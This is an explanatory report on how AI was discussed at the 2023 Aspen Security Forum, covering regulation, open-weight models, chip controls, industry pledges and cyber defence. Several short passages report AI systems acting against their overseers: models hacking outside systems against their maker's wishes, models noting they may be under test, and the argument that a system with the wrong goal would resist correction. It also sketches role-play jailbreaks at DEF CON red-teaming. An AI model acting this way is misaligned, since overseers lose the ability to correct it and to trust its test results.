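# Generative AI at the 2023 Aspen Security Forum

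## The forum in July 2023 and the place of AI on its agenda

The Aspen Security Forum is an annual conference on national security and foreign policy in Aspen, Colorado. Its fourteenth meeting, from 18 to 21 July 2023, was the first summer forum after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or code on request) to a mass public. US officials and executives from Google and Microsoft said publicly how they expected the technology to affect cyber attacks, elections and weapons, and how far governments should regulate it.

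The Aspen Strategy Group, which runs the forum, began as a yearly meeting on arms control that the strategist Paul Doty started at the Aspen Institute in 1971. William Perry, Brent Scowcroft and Joseph Nye turned it into a formal body in 1984. Its bipartisan membership includes former officials, legislators, academics, journalists and business leaders, who, by the group's own account, talk privately and off the record. The forum is the public counterpart to these private discussions and dates from 2010, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Past Forums*. Anja Manuel, a former State Department official, was executive director of both the group and the forum in 2023 and still is. She also sat on two of the forum's three panels that dealt with AI that year.

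Speakers at the forum are mostly serving or recently retired officials and officers. Aspen Institute's *Agenda Announced for 2023 Aspen Security Forum* (2023), a press release from the week before, listed current and former US officials and officers, foreign ministers, business leaders, academics and journalists. Passes had sold out by then, but anyone could watch the main stage free online. Sessions were either "fireside chats" or panels. A fireside chat is a one-to-one interview, usually of half an hour, though the most senior guests (the secretary of state, the CIA director, the national security adviser) got 45 minutes. A panel has two to four speakers and a moderator, and lasts between 30 and 50 minutes. Journalists from outlets such as NBC, the *Financial Times* and the *New York Times* asked the questions in both, and often left a few minutes for the audience. Four panellists sharing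 45 minutes have little time to develop an argument, and a speaker can usually avoid a question.

### Generative AI that summer

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. Later that month, Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. On 30 May, hundreds of scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Warnings about AI were "ubiquitous" by then, according to the introduction to *What Are the Perils and Promise of Artificial Intelligence?*, a discussion The National Interest held on 6 July. In the Aspen Security Forum's *Democracy, Security, and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Microsoft president Brad Smith told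 the audience that people that summer were asking whether these machines would destroy us all.

Governments were still working out what to do about AI. The European Union was furthest along among the Western powers. Its parliament had settled its position on the AI Act in June and was negotiating the final text with the member states. In Washington, Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was running briefings to teach senators about AI before they legislated, and he planned a longer series of "insight forums" to follow. Arati Prabhakar, the White House science policy chief, had spoken at the second briefing, and she said in Aspen Security Forum's *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that more than half the Senate had come to a secure room to hear it. The UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI on 18 July, the day the forum opened. James Cleverly, the British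 foreign secretary, chaired that meeting in New York and was on stage in Aspen the next morning. His government was planning a summit on AI safety for the autumn.

### Two titles out of thirty-five

AI was more prominent in the organisers' list of questions than in their timetable. In the welcome message printed with the agenda, Manuel asked participants ten questions (Aspen Security Forum, 2023). The first was how the world could work towards responsible development and use of AI. The third concerned possible cooperation between the United States and China on AI, climate change and nuclear non-proliferation.

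The Aspen Security Forum agenda has 17 interviews and 18 panels on the main stage, totaling just under twenty hours. Two panels had AI in the title and took up an hour and a quarter. A third, a half-hour panel on arms control, turned largely to AI after some opening questions about Chinese warheads and New START, the last big nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia.

| Date | Session | Speakers | Moderator |
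|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July, 4:35 pm | The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence | Arati Prabhakar, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs; Heidi Heitkamp, former senator for North Dakota and head of the University of Chicago's Institute of Politics; Anja Manuel | Ryan Heath, Axios |
| 20 July, 4:00 pm | Democracy, Security, and Artificial Intelligence | Rob Joyce, director of cybersecurity, National Security Agency (NSA); Brad Smith, vice chair and president, Microsoft | Susan Glasser, *The New Yorker* |
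| 21 July, 12:00 noon | New Technologies and Old Treaties: Are International Limits on Weapons Still Possible? | Mark Esper, partner, Red Cell (a venture capital firm), and former secretary of defense; Bonnie Jenkins, under secretary of state for arms control and international security; Anja Manuel | David Sanger, *The New York Times* |

The war in Ukraine and the rivalry with China and Russia took up far more of the forum's time than AI. The agenda understates this because few session titles name those countries, but the guests included the Chinese ambassador, the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, President Zelenskyy (by video link), his chief of staff, and the journalist Christo Grozev, who investigates Russia for Bellingcat. Judging by titles and guests, sessions on the three countries ran to about four hours, and interviewers brought them up in most of the others. Steve Clemons,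 who moderated several sessions and kept a diary for Semafor, wrote that China came up in every interview on the first day and was absent only from a magic show by a former acting director of the CIA.

The interview with William Burns, the serving CIA director, followed the same pattern. Mary Louise Kelly of NPR began with Russia, then asked about Ukraine, Iran, China and the coming election. Near the end, she asked what journalists neglect, and Burns raised the "revolution of technology". Kelly replied that they would need another hour to discuss it.

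### Who spoke for the industry

Kent Walker of Google and Brad Smith of Microsoft were on the programme. Both are lawyers who run their companies' dealings with governments, and neither builds models. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which made Smith the speaker most closely connected to that company. The published agenda lists nobody from OpenAI or from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It also lists no alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their makers intend and how those systems come to do otherwise.

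Sponsorship may explain part of this. Google and Microsoft both sponsored the forum, according to the Aspen Institute release, and Google also hosted a breakfast on 20 July at which two of its vice presidents appeared with an official from the Department of Homeland Security. PayPal, Intel, the rocket company United Launch Alliance and the Walton Family Foundation were also sponsors represented on the main stage. But sponsorship was not required, since the chief strategy officer of Anduril, a weapons company not on the list of sponsors, also spoke.

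The absences narrowed the discussion. Nobody on the three panels could describe firsthand how the newest models behaved in testing, or make the technical case for the fear behind the May statement. When that fear came up, Heitkamp and Smith both referred to film plots, though Smith added that the concern should be taken seriously.

Both companies had speakers at the forum within two years. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, was on a panel in July 2024, in Aspen Security Forum's *Democratic Resilience in the Age of AI* (2024). A year later, Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025) paired Katrina Mulligan, from OpenAI's government business, with Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security. In 2026 Chhabra was on the China panel, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Tune in for Special Broadcasts from the 2026 Aspen Security Forum* (2026). All three work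 in policy or government roles, so these sessions still had no alignment researcher from either company.

### Terms

The speakers used several technical terms, some of them loosely. A *foundation model* is a large, costly, general-purpose model on which people build many applications. One example is GPT-4, which ran in both ChatGPT and Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Manuel told the audience on 19 July that such models cost $100 million or more to train. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are available for anyone to download and run. Meta released Llama 2 as an open-weight model on the day the forum opened. The speakers called such models "open source", although that term strictly includes further rights, such as the right to see and change a program's code.

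*Red-teaming* means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. In July 2023, Google and other companies were about to let outsiders red-team their chatbots at DEF CON, a hackers' convention a few weeks away.

A *deepfake* is AI-made audio, image or video in which a real person appears to say or do something they did not. Heitkamp knew of a senator whose staff had made a deepfake of him, to show him what was possible or perhaps to frighten him into action. An *influence operation* is a covert campaign, usually by a state, to shape opinion in another country. In the best-known one, employees of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, posed as Americans on social media before the 2016 presidential election.

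The military distinguishes between a *human in the loop*, who must approve each action before the machine takes it, and a *human on the loop*, who watches the machine act by itself and can stop it. In Aspen Security Forum's *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (2023), Esper wanted a human in the loop for any decision about nuclear weapons. He was content with a human on the loop for the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles, where waiting for approval could mean losing the ship.

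The *voluntary commitments* are the safety pledges that seven AI companies made at the White House on 21 July, the forum's last day.

### Recordings and transcripts

The forum put all 35 of its sessions on YouTube and published a list of the recordings. It also published software-generated transcripts, which are quicker to use than the recordings but much less reliable. Each page of the downloadable versions, such as the forum's transcript of *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence*, begins with a warning that the text is an automated transcription, that it may contain inaccuracies, and that readers should also refer to the recording.

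The warning is deserved. Many of the errors are harmless because readers can tell what was meant, as with "GT four" for GPT-4 or "skiff" for SCIF, a room where officials handle secrets. Others make the meaning unclear. Heitkamp, asking how much had really changed with generative AI, is transcribed as saying "is this like when I Bible moment", and her actual words could be confirmed only from the recording. Walker, talking about DEF CON, is transcribed as promising "external mentoring" of Google's models. He almost certainly said red-teaming, since Heath immediately explains that skilled people will go in and try to break the systems.

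Speaker labels can also be wrong, and those errors are harder to spot. In Aspen Security Forum's *Fireside Chat with Alejandro N. Mayorkas*, the homeland security secretary's account of his parents' flight from Cuba is attributed to his interviewer, Fareed Zakaria. The question that prompted it is attributed to Jane Harman, a former member of Congress who was in the audience. When Harman later greets Mayorkas, who goes by Ali, the transcript gives his name as "ally my Yorkers".

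One of the interviews, the session with the CIA's director, has a second transcript, published by the agency itself. CIA's *Fireside Chat with William Burns* (2023) can be compared with Aspen Security Forum's *Fireside Chat with William Burns* (2023). Kelly describes the agency as "an apolitical institution" in the CIA's text, but as "a political institution" in the forum's. Burns speaks of the damage that Russia's blockade of grain did to some of the "most vulnerable societies" on earth, which the forum's version renders as "most tolerant". The CIA's text is cleaner throughout, but it has errors of its own. In one place it prints "U.S. Intelligence Committee" where Burns plainly meant the intelligence community, which the forum's software transcribed correctly.

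The automated transcripts are good enough to establish what a speaker argued, because people on a panel repeat themselves and answer one another. Their exact wording is safe to quote only where the sense is clear. Small words such as "not", and any figure or name that comes up only once, need to be checked against the recording.

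## 19 July: the White House and Google on managing AI's risks

Ryan Heath of Axios opened the forum's first AI panel by complaining that "extreme voices" had dominated the debate for six months. He wanted to spend forty minutes on the "messy middle", and the discussion mostly stayed there, according to the Aspen Security Forum's transcript. The most important remark came from Arati Prabhakar, the White House science chief, who admitted that nobody had a way of knowing whether an AI model was safe.

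### Four classes of risk and a missing test

Prabhakar sorted the risks into four classes. The first was damage to truth, trust and democracy. The second was safety and security, including self-driving cars, cyber attacks and biosecurity. The third covered privacy, civil rights and biased algorithms. The fourth was jobs and the economy, which she treated as a very different category. She did not list AI systems acting against their makers' intentions as a separate class.

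She thought existing law already covered much of this. Using a cloned voice to commit fraud is still fraud, for example, and four federal agencies had issued a joint statement that spring reminding people that existing law applied. She worried about enforcement, because AI would make such offences faster and more common and would create new forms of them. Google's write-up of the forum, *On the Ground* (2023), quotes her remark that many of the harms "happen to already be illegal" under a heading about not starting from scratch on regulation, but leaves out what she said about the models themselves.

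Heath asked about the release of large open-source models. Prabhakar replied that any AI system should be safe and effective before it is released, whether a company sells access to it or gives it away, but that "we actually don't have tools and methods today" to tell whether it is. Heath asked whether the models were therefore by definition not safe and effective. She said she didn't know, and that "that's a bad place to be". Axios' headline the next day was *White House can't say what AI is safe* (2023).

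American law requires a new drug to be "safe and effective." A drug trial tests one fixed substance on one illness at a set dose, but a chatbot accepts any request in any wording, so testers can try only a small fraction of what users will ask. In 2023 they also had no agreed list of failures that should keep a model off the market. Manuel doubted that an agency like the Food and Drug Administration would suit a general-purpose technology, and the panel had no alternative to propose.

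### Regulating uses

Kent Walker of Google proposed that regulators develop benchmarks for each use of AI, with strict rules for the risky ones, instead of looking for a single test. He argued that a general standard for evaluating models is very hard to write, but that regulators have decades of experience with health care, finance and transport. Most people would call other uses of AI, such as search, maps and email, low-risk.

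He then called for responsibility to be divided in a "layered" system of governance (the transcript has "linear", probably in error). Companies would come first and build security into their products. Industry bodies would set common standards, as Underwriters Laboratories does for electrical goods. These bodies can move faster than governments, and their standards can later become the basis of law. Governments would regulate particular fields. International frameworks, which the G7 and the OECD had begun to discuss, would deal with security risks that cross borders.

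This approach has considerable merit. Medical and bank regulators understand the harm that a wrong diagnosis or a bad loan can do, and they don't have to define intelligence to regulate either. The approach also suits Google, since rules about uses fall largely on the hospital or bank that deploys a model and leave its maker freer to release it. The main weakness is that some abilities are dangerous before anyone has chosen a use. A model that can break into computer networks can do so whether its customer is a hospital or a bank, and no sector's regulator is responsible for that.

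Walker's approach is still close to official American thinking. Michael Kratsios, who now has Prabhakar's job, said at the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi that he favours regulating AI sector by sector, MeriTalk reported.

### Models that anyone can download

Prabhakar said that until a few months earlier, people had assumed that progress in AI depended purely on more computing power. Then capable models began to spread. The transcript gives the cause as "luck", but she may well have said "leaks", since the parameters of Meta's first Llama model had leaked in March. She said she would have called this democratising the technology when she was a venture capitalist and proliferation when she was at the Defense Department, and she thought both words were true.

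Manuel said a government might be able to regulate the few companies that can afford to train a foundation model, because they are easy to find. But smaller and cheaper models, some of them open, were multiplying, and Manuel said "you sort of despair" of ever setting standards for those and holding to them. Prabhakar agreed with this description.

Meta had released Llama 2 the day before, but nobody on stage named it. It didn't fit Manuel's division, because a rich and well-known company had paid for the training and then given the model away. A government could have regulated Meta before the release, but afterwards it would have had to regulate everyone with a copy. Any control of open-weight models therefore has to come before publication, and officials deciding which models to restrict would need the test that Prabhakar had just said was missing. In July 2024 the Commerce Department concluded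 that the evidence did not justify restrictions and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

### "Not the first AI regulations"

Heath wondered whether the United States had gained something by moving more slowly than Europe and China. Walker thought it had. He said countries should race to write the best rules, "not the first AI regulations", and that six months or a year spent finding the right mix of law and self-regulation would be time well spent. Prabhakar expected regulation to come in waves, as each area became ready for it, but she was less willing to wait and saw urgent steps the government could take immediately.

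A grandmother in the audience objected to the waiting. She had been to a disturbing lecture on children and AI, and she described a phone call in which a cloned voice says a family member is being held for ransom. She asked how companies could release the next thing when nobody controlled this one. Walker replied that the answer was technological safeguards against abuse. Heitkamp told her that she couldn't count on the government alone to protect her children. Prabhakar said people had to keep "bright and dark" in mind at the same time.

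The woman was asking for Prabhakar's own standard, safety before release, but none of them pointed this out. Her example also shows the limit of the argument about existing law, because extortion is a crime everywhere and yet that does little to help a family that cannot tell who is calling.

Walker had spoken of a year, but more than three have passed. Heitkamp had told the audience to take comfort from Congress's bipartisan and "measured" approach. In July 2025 Charlie Dent, a former Republican congressman who runs briefings on AI for members, told the Aspen Security Forum that the parties were still not firmly divided on AI, and that what Congress should do was still "an open question". In 2026 the White House proposed a national policy framework (White House, 2026), which the AGORA database of AI policy lists as not enacted.

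### Lawsuits as a regulator

Heitkamp thought the others were neglecting the courts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from most liability for what their users post. She compared it to a rule against suing a bulletin board for what people pin to it. Internet companies grew enormously under that protection. In her opinion, it doesn't cover generative AI, "because a product is being created". She expected lawsuits over copyright and over the use of people's images and data.

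She argued from this that regulation, usually seen as a burden on companies, can also protect them, because a company that follows an accepted standard has a defence when somebody sues. Regulation "can be a sword, but it's also a shield", she said. Google will listen to complaints because it has a reputation to protect, but she said a start-up with one hot product may not, so the way to restrain it is to put its investors' money at risk through lawsuits.

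Her reading of the statute is plausible. The protection covers information from "another information content provider", and a chatbot's maker at least helps compose its sentences. A company could answer that the model only recombines other people's text at a user's request, much as a search engine shows extracts from pages. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with a suit against Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, over her son's suicide. The judge accepted that the app could count as a product under liability law but did not settle whether the statute protects chatbot makers.

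Daniel Lubetzky, the founder of the snack company Kind, asked Walker what lessons to draw from Section 230. He said that advertisers had used his likeness days earlier to sell weight-loss gummies, and that Google earns money from false advertising. Walker said the internet had been good for the world on balance, and that the share of YouTube views going to videos that break the site's rules had fallen from one in a hundred to one in a thousand. He did not say whether Google should be liable for the advertisements, or for what its chatbot writes. Heitkamp, who had helped pass the 2018 amendment that removed some of the law's protection in sex-trafficking cases, partly blamed courts that had read the law too broadly.

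### Heitkamp and Prabhakar on privacy

Prabhakar named a privacy law as a step that Congress could take immediately. Congress had come very close to passing one. Heitkamp said it hadn't done so because voters weren't asking for it. If you knocked on doors in a Pennsylvania swing district, she said, people would talk about gun violence, education and jobs, and if you asked about privacy, they would say they lost it years ago. She didn't much mind the loss herself, because she used to pay AOL $20 a month and now gets free email in return for seeing an occasional ad for a blouse.

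Prabhakar answered that the loss had "crept up on us". She linked it to addictive behaviour online, political polarisation and teenagers' poor mental health, and thought the harm was too diffuse for politics to handle well. The two agreed to disagree after Heitkamp said those were problems of access, because parents hand a child a tablet and don't watch what the child does with it.

Heitkamp and Prabhakar were partly addressing different questions, and both could be right. Heitkamp was predicting what voters would reward, while Prabhakar was making a claim about causes, for which she offered no evidence on stage. The first test of Heitkamp's prediction supported it. The American Privacy Rights Act, the most serious later attempt at a general privacy law, stalled in a House committee in June 2024.

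### Films and dormitories

The panel gave little weight to the fear that AI might escape human control. Heitkamp attributed public anxiety to *Jurassic Park*, the Terminator and journalists who say "boo" whenever AI comes up. She called generative AI an iteration of something people had used for years, and wanted everyone to talk more about how exciting it was. Prabhakar was gentler. She said some conversations about AI were science fiction and some were philosophy, and that she sometimes felt she was in a freshman dormitory at midnight. She said those conversations should continue, but that sensible policy had to start from what people and companies do: how they build a system, what data they train it on, how they use it and what happens as a result.

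That advice suits most of her four classes. It doesn't answer the people who had signed the statement on extinction in May, whose argument doesn't depend on malice or robots. Developers train a model's behaviour rather than writing it line by line, so they can't just look up what it will do in a new situation. They are making these systems more capable and giving them more freedom to act, under heavy competition. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal has reason to avoid correction, which would stop it from reaching that goal. And some failures might be too large to learn from. Lawsuits and sector regulators respond to harm after it happens, which assumes that the harm is limited and that someone is left to pay.

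A few minutes before the dormitory remark, Prabhakar herself had said that nobody could tell whether a model was safe, which is one of the argument's premises. One could still think the later steps are unlikely, but nobody on stage argued that they were.

The fear has since appeared in company documents. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A prospectus is weak evidence of how likely a risk is, since lawyers list every conceivable one. Basu also reports that OpenAI's models had begun hacking outside systems, months after executives brushed aside internal warnings, which bears more directly on the panel. An AI system was doing what its maker did not want, and the problem was not specific to any sector, though it was not a catastrophe.

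### Chips and China

Manuel disagreed with those in Washington who believed they could "export control our way out of this problem". She said that four of the world's top ten AI companies were Chinese by one count, and that Baidu's chatbot Ernie was getting better every month. She also rejected the idea that Beijing's regulation had crippled Chinese entrepreneurs. In her view, the government had given them clear areas to work in, such as surveillance and object recognition, and they were excellent in those. She thought the October 2022 controls on advanced chips were partly right, but that nobody should expect them to really slow China down.

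Two days later, on the arms control panel, she was milder. According to the Aspen Security Forum's transcript, she said the controls were slowing Chinese generative AI "a little bit" and would work in part and for a limited time. The two remarks differ mostly in emphasis. She had first been arguing with people who expected too much from the controls, and was now listing the tools available.

Other speakers split over the controls according to their jobs. Ylli Bajraktari, who runs the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, defended them in Aspen Security Forum's *U.S. Competitiveness* (2023) as the "protect" half of a policy that also included building chip factories at home. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, argued against them in Aspen Security Forum's *Semiconductors and National Security* (2023). He said China took 25 to 30 percent of American chip exports, and without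 that income his industry would build fewer factories and do less research. Gelsinger had an obvious interest, and Senator John Cornyn said as much in Aspen Security Forum's *A View From the Hill* (2023), where he argued that chief executives answer to shareholders and that national security is the senators' job. Yet Cornyn's own bill would only have made American companies disclose investments in Chinese technology such as AI, without banning them.

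Manuel wrongly said that the government had tightened the limits on Nvidia's chips "a couple of weeks ago". It was only considering this, and CNAS (2023), the Center for a New American Security, dates the new rules to 17 October. The error matters because until then Nvidia could legally sell China the H800, a chip it had designed to stay just inside the 2022 limits. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported using about two thousand H800s to train the model behind its breakthrough of January 2025. Dent told the forum that summer that DeepSeek's technology might not be the best but was maybe "good enough", and that this had frightened a lot of people. Manuel's scepticism looks right about the early controls, but DeepSeek's success is poor evidence about stricter ones, because the company bought its chips through a gap in the early rules.

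### From pledges to an accord

During the panel, Heath asked Prabhakar whether she would like an invitation to look "under the hood" of Google's models. She deflected, and although he told her that she would have to answer, she never fully did. A partial answer came two days later, on 21 July, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, protect the models' parameters from theft, and publish what the models could and could not do. According to Manuel, Prabhakar had left Aspen early to get the pledges released. There was no penalty for breaking them. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined in September, according to a White House text that Longterm Wiki reproduces.

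President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 made part of this mandatory by requiring developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump scrapped the order less than fifteen months later, on his first day back in office, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) noted when covering a new order. In July 2025, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI told the forum that the government needed to see "under the hood" before release but still had no routine way to do so, and relied on people like her picking up the phone.

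Trump's June 2026 order created such a routine, but only for companies that volunteer. Federal officials may vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, according to Newsday (2026). In September a group of campaigners was still asking the administration to publish its framework for these reviews, arguing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress could hardly write good law without seeing it.

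The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) followed on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed again, joined by Nvidia and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, did not sign this time. Basu reports that Trump called the one-page text "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord provides for four layers of control and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members.

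Walker's 2023 scheme also had layers, but he said government regulation was obviously one of them. The accord refers only vaguely to future laws. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president spoke that day of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The officials in charge are also different. Prabhakar ran a science office, whereas the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the new task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

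The accord now has deadlines, which Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will check its models' alignment, so that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and a board committee should have met by then to review compliance. The wording about access sets a rule for the model itself, whatever its use, and Walker had thought that kind of rule too hard to write.

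### Can anyone certify a model now?

Auditors need a standard to assess companies against. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may do the assessments or what makes an assessor independent. Two companies could keep the same promise with checks of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does lack these definitions.

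Prabhakar named the harder problem. Walker's example of progress in 2023 was the upcoming public test at DEF CON, where more than two thousand people attacked eight companies' models that August. Some of the attacks that worked were ordinary requests to play a role or write a story, which look much like innocent use. The companies learned where their models failed, but red-teaming can't show that a model is safe, because attackers who find nothing may have missed the right question.

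Testers have far better tools today, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, examines some models before release. But testers have also found a problem that nobody raised in Aspen. A model's output sometimes includes a remark that it may be being tested. Test results are a guide to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both. A model that makes such a remark may still behave as it would in ordinary use, but if it behaves well, examiners cannot tell from the result alone whether it would do so anyway or did so because of the test.

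Nobody can yet certify a general-purpose model as safe the way a regulator certifies a drug. The auditors that the six companies are to hire by the end of December can establish only whether a company has the controls it described and whether its staff use them.

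## 20 July: the NSA and Microsoft on cyber attacks, and what officials said about elections

On the third afternoon of the forum, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that AI would give defenders a "huge advantage" over hackers, at least in the near term. Brad Smith of Microsoft had just said that defence was winning the cyber war in Ukraine. Susan Glasser of *The New Yorker* had first asked about a recent breach in which Chinese spies read the US commerce secretary's email in Microsoft's cloud.

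### The stolen key

Joyce called the theft "a fairly traditional threat", according to the Aspen Security Forum's transcript. He said that states spy, and that their targets have to defend themselves and push back. He was more disturbed by another Chinese campaign, in which hackers were establishing access to American critical infrastructure to prepare for a possible conflict over Taiwan. Smith spoke of the intruders' "growing sophistication", and nobody asked what Microsoft had done wrong.

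Eight months later, the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explained how the theft worked. It came from the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that investigates major cyber incidents for the government. When someone logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a digital token that the mail server accepts as proof of who they are. The system signs each token with a secret key, so anyone who has the key can make a token for any user. The hackers had a key from 2016 that Microsoft had meant to retire in March 2021. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a second flaw the servers for business and government mail accepted it too. With the key and this flaw, the hackers could open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world. They got into the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organisations and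 took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Microsoft didn't notice. The State Department did, on 15 June, and an alert rule that its own staff had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", helped confirm the problem the next day. The rule depended on a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. (The day before the Aspen panel, Microsoft promised to give more customers such logs at no extra cost.)

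The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. After admitting to the board that its public explanation of the theft was wrong, Microsoft left it uncorrected for months, and it still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key. But an hour after the panel, CIA director William Burns had credited the government with detecting the theft and said Microsoft "acted very efficiently" once it knew, according to the CIA's transcript.

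The board's account doesn't mention AI, but it casts some doubt on the argument that defenders will win because they have more resources, since few defenders have more than Microsoft.

### Can AI spot AI?

Glasser suggested that generative AI would make attackers much more effective, for instance because bad English would no longer give away a foreign hacker's phishing email. Joyce replied that AI was "pretty good at finding material created by artificial intelligence", and that defenders had far more resources than "the criminals or the small activities" planning to misuse it, a comparison that did not include China.

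OpenAI withdrew its tool for detecting AI-written text on 20 July 2023, the day of the panel, which weakened his first reason. A notice on *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) attributes the withdrawal to the tool's "low rate of accuracy". The classifier had caught 26 percent of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human-written ones. At those rates, if someone had run 1,000 texts through it, 100 of them written by AI, it would have flagged 26 of those and 81 written by people, so about three out of four flags would have been wrong.

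Text detectors have since become much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the best commercial detector made almost no errors on passages of reasonable length. Detectors of fake pictures and sound have done worse outside the laboratory. Chandra and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024 and found that they scored 45 to 50 percent lower than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

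In 2023, a flawless AI-written email from a stranger was a little suspicious. Now honest people write emails and code with AI every day, so for most purposes even a perfect detector of AI output would be little help in identifying attacks.

Joyce's point works better for break-ins, which defenders recognise by what an intruder does rather than by who wrote the code. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports Google's finding that AI attack tools are faster but less stealthy and leave obvious traces. Those traces help defenders who can react in time. But The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes an intrusion at an internet provider in which the attackers, using a tool called CyberStrikeAI, planted web shells (small programs that let an intruder control a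 machine remotely) on three servers within 13 minutes, by which time a human analyst might not have opened the first alert.

According to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026), four of the first five attacks using AI agents that Switzerland confirmed were successful, two of them against critical infrastructure. Failed attacks often go unreported, so the usual success rate is probably lower.

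### Who has more resources?

Joyce was surely right about the totals, since governments, banks and technology companies together spend far more on security than criminals spend on crime. But most of that money doesn't help a hospital or a town's water company, and attackers can choose their targets.

AI has also made hacking easier for the "small activities" that Joyce expected defenders to outspend. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) summarises Anthropic's conclusion that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over everyone else. One operation Anthropic disrupted was a workshop run by Chinese undergraduates that produced exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports a similar warning from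 Google the same week.

The best argument on his side is that attackers and defenders can both use AI to search a program for flaws, but defenders repair the ones they find. NCC Group, a security company, makes this point and adds that defenders can use the most capable models openly, while attackers have to hide what they are doing. In August 2025 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of a contest for systems that find and fix bugs without human help. The finalists found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43. They also found 18 that nobody had planted.

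A patch protects only the people who install it, and they have little time. In mid-2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, then the open-weight model with the strongest hacking skills, and found it four to seven months behind the best closed models. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. So once a closed model can find a class of flaw, defenders have perhaps half a year before anyone can download a model that finds it too. Phone makers and cloud companies can patch within that time, but many hospitals and factories can't. Meanwhile, closed models keep improving. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. The next two models it reported on were well ahead of that trend.

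At the forum in July 2025, Jeh Johnson, a former homeland security secretary, said that attackers had been more ingenious and aggressive than defenders for as long as he had followed the subject (Aspen Security Forum, *From Cybercrime to Deepfakes*, 2025). But Ginny Badanes of Microsoft said that most people in cyber defence expected AI to help them more than it helped attackers, because it makes attacks easier to review.

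Joyce may still have been right about 2023 and 2024, when hackers mostly used chatbots for routine tasks such as writing phishing emails. Nobody can settle this by counting, because successful defence leaves little to count. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) calls the possible changes in the balance between attack and defence "both significant and difficult to measure". Joyce had said the benefits to defence would come first, but official opinion has since reversed that order. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a joint warning from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, says that AI will improve defence "over time" and is already making threats faster and larger.

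### Brad Smith's safety brakes

Glasser asked Smith whether his principle of keeping AI under human control was feasible. Smith replied that people had built safety devices into earlier technologies, such as circuit breakers for electricity, emergency brakes for buses and safety brakes for lifts. He said AI should have "safety brakes" too, both around the model and in the data centre where it runs, certainly wherever it controls electricity, water or traffic.

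His one exception was cyber defence, where he wanted AI to respond "at machine speed". He said that in 2022 an AI system had detected and responded to an attack on a Ukrainian shipping company before any human noticed it. His account is the only source for this, and he didn't name the company or say what the system had done. Similar cases have followed. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Attacks Surge as Microsoft Process 100 Trillion Signals Daily* mentions one at a global shipping firm, where defences stopped ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files to extort money, 68 seconds after it started.

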